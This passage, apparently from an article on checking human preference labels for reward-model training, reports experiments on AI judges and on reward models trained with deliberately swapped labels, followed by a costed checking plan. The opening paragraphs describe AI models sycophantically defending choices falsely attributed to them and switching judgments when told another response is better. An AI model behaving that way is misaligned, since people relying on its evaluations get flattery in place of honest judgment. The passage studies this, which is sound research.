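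Wu tested this alongside the experiment on human raters. Fifteen AI models each judged 200 pairs and explained their choices. Wu then told them they had made the opposite choice, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked for more detail. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told it that it had preferred A, it praised A for being direct and criticised B for going off on a tangent.

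In the main test, nine models accepted the false statement in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models did better than people, but they had an advantage because their earlier explanation was still in their context. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false statement with or without the explanation, although Wu's abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's jump as if it were typical.

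Mild disagreement had a much bigger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. (The median covers 13 models because a procedural error spoiled the test for two others.) Some of the pairs were close enough to make switching reasonable, but it is unlikely that nine in ten were. An interviewer who hints at a preferred answer will learn even less from these models than from a human rater. Newer models may be more robust.

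AI judges are cheap to test. A researcher can show one the same pair with and without bold type, in both orders and as often as needed, and earlier trials don't affect later ones. This measures the effect of formatting directly, so the judge's explanation matters less. However, the results apply only to that judge, not to human raters.

### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on deliberately damaged labels, which helps to show where checking is most worthwhile. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, then trained two small models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On unaltered test pairs, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the training pairs were swapped for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger. Wu estimates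 that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the true error rates were higher. The reward models that developers use are larger still and may tolerate more errors.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy hardly registers this damage. To see why, suppose raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of labels is swapped at random. The share of labels that favor A becomes

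$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.80 and $s$ is 0.20, then $p'$ is 0.68. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, a drop of nearly half. But A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the model counts as correct on an accuracy test both times.

Wu's figures for the smaller model follow this pattern.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model's preference changed |
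|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

When 10% of the labels were swapped, the model's preference changed on about 11% of the test pairs. Roughly 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

A smaller score gap does no harm by itself, because halving every score would leave the ranking of responses unchanged. So Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with the undamaged model. The picks got worse as the damage increased, and at 50% damage they were no better than random. Every damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses available, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

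The damaged models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When labels carry less information about substance, a model can rely instead on a surface feature that is easy to learn.

### Why close pairs matter most

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the clearest pairs, those with the largest score gaps, changed the smaller model's preference in 23% of test pairs. Swapping the closest pairs changed it in 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random did, and nearly eliminated the score gap.

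Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. In training, each label changes the score gap by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice. Once the model gives the right choice in a clear pair a probability of 0.95, another correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05. In a close pair where that probability is 0.55, the strength is 0.45, so the model still learns from correct labels.

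This explanation must be incomplete, because a wrong label on the clear pair pushes hardest, at 0.95. Perhaps the model can still learn obvious distinctions from the remaining labels, which outweigh the wrong one, while few other labels help it learn the fine distinctions found in close pairs. That is a guess, and the result itself comes from one dataset and two small models.

Raters also seem least reliable on close pairs, judging by the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Checks should therefore concentrate on pairs where raters marked one response as slightly better, pairs they disagreed on, and pairs where someone reversed their choice when they saw the pair again.

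Some checks still have to cover clear pairs. Unlike Wu's random swaps, errors from a shared misreading all go in the same direction, and raters often make them with confidence. If the raters all favor length, the reward model will learn to favor it too, and its accuracy on other labels from the same raters will still look excellent.

Suppose close pairs make up 30% of the data, and a researcher checks 140 close pairs and 60 clear ones. If 25% of the close labels and 5% of the clear ones are wrong, the raw error rate in the sample is 19%. This overstates the error rate in the whole dataset, because close pairs make up 70% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the data gives 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5%, or 11%.

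### A staged plan

For a job of 100,000 labels at $0.50 each, the checks could run in this order:

1. Before labelling starts, interview five raters about a few practice pairs. A misreading is cheapest to fix while there are no labels to replace.
2. During labelling, run cheap checks on everyone. Repeat 5% of the items, record how long each pair stays on screen and how far the rater scrolls, and ask 300 raters one question about what the criterion means.
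3. Give a sample of raters crossed pairs hidden among their ordinary work. With 40 raters judging 50 pairs each, the researcher can estimate how much a surface feature sways the group, though not each individual.
4. Keep ten interviews for raters whose results conflict.

| Check | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Repeats of 5% of items | $2,500 |
| One question about meaning to 300 raters | $380 |
| 2,000 judgments of crossed pairs | $1,000 |
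| Building 100 sets of crossed pairs, at half an hour each | $3,000 |
| 15 interviews | $4,050 |
| Total | $10,930 |

The checks cost a total of 22% of the $50,000 labelling budget. On a job ten times larger, only the repeats would have to grow, so the total would be under 7% of the budget.

Interviews are most useful when the evidence about a rater conflicts, because at least one source must be misleading. A rater may write "accuracy" in every rationale but still choose the longer response in most crossed pairs. Another may make the same choice every time a pair is repeated but disagree with all the other raters, which could mean that they interpret the criterion differently or know the subject better. A third may define "helpful" exactly as the guidelines do, then choose against that definition when shown a new pair. Raters whose choices change at random on repeated pairs are not worth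 interviewing.

### What to do about each finding

The right response depends on why the labels are wrong.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Raters take the criterion to mean something the developer did not intend | Rewrite the criterion with concrete examples and replace the affected labels |
| Raters understand the criterion but let formatting outweigh errors they can spot | Retrain them on crossed pairs, with feedback on their own choices |
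| Raters can't spot the errors | Give them more time or a way to check facts, or hire specialists |
| Raters see the same strengths in each response but weigh them differently | Split the question, for example into accuracy and clarity |
| Raters often reverse their slight preferences | Allow ties and give these labels less weight in training |
| A rater chooses at random, or by length whatever the content | Discard that rater's labels after someone has reviewed them |
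| Neither response gives any reason to prefer it, as with two polite greetings | Discard the labels, or ask only whether each response is acceptable |

To give a label less weight, researchers multiply its training penalty by a number between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, a penalty of 1.17 becomes 0.585. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing the weights on how consistent each rater is, but consistency alone would give a high weight to a rater who always picks the longer response. Researchers should first check each rater on the crossed pairs, then weight by consistency only the labels of raters who pass.

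Splitting the question also adds work, because raters have to make more judgments per pair and someone has to decide how to combine the separate answers into one score. The developer may have been hoping the raters would make that decision.

After rewriting a criterion, the developer has to decide whether to replace the old labels. A sensible test is to have raters judge 200 of the old pairs again under the new wording and another 200 under the old wording. The second group is needed because raters reverse some choices even when the wording stays the same. In the retest mentioned above, raters reversed 32% of their choices within three days on an unchanged task. If the reversal rate under the old wording were also 32% here, the rate under the new wording would have to be about 46% for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
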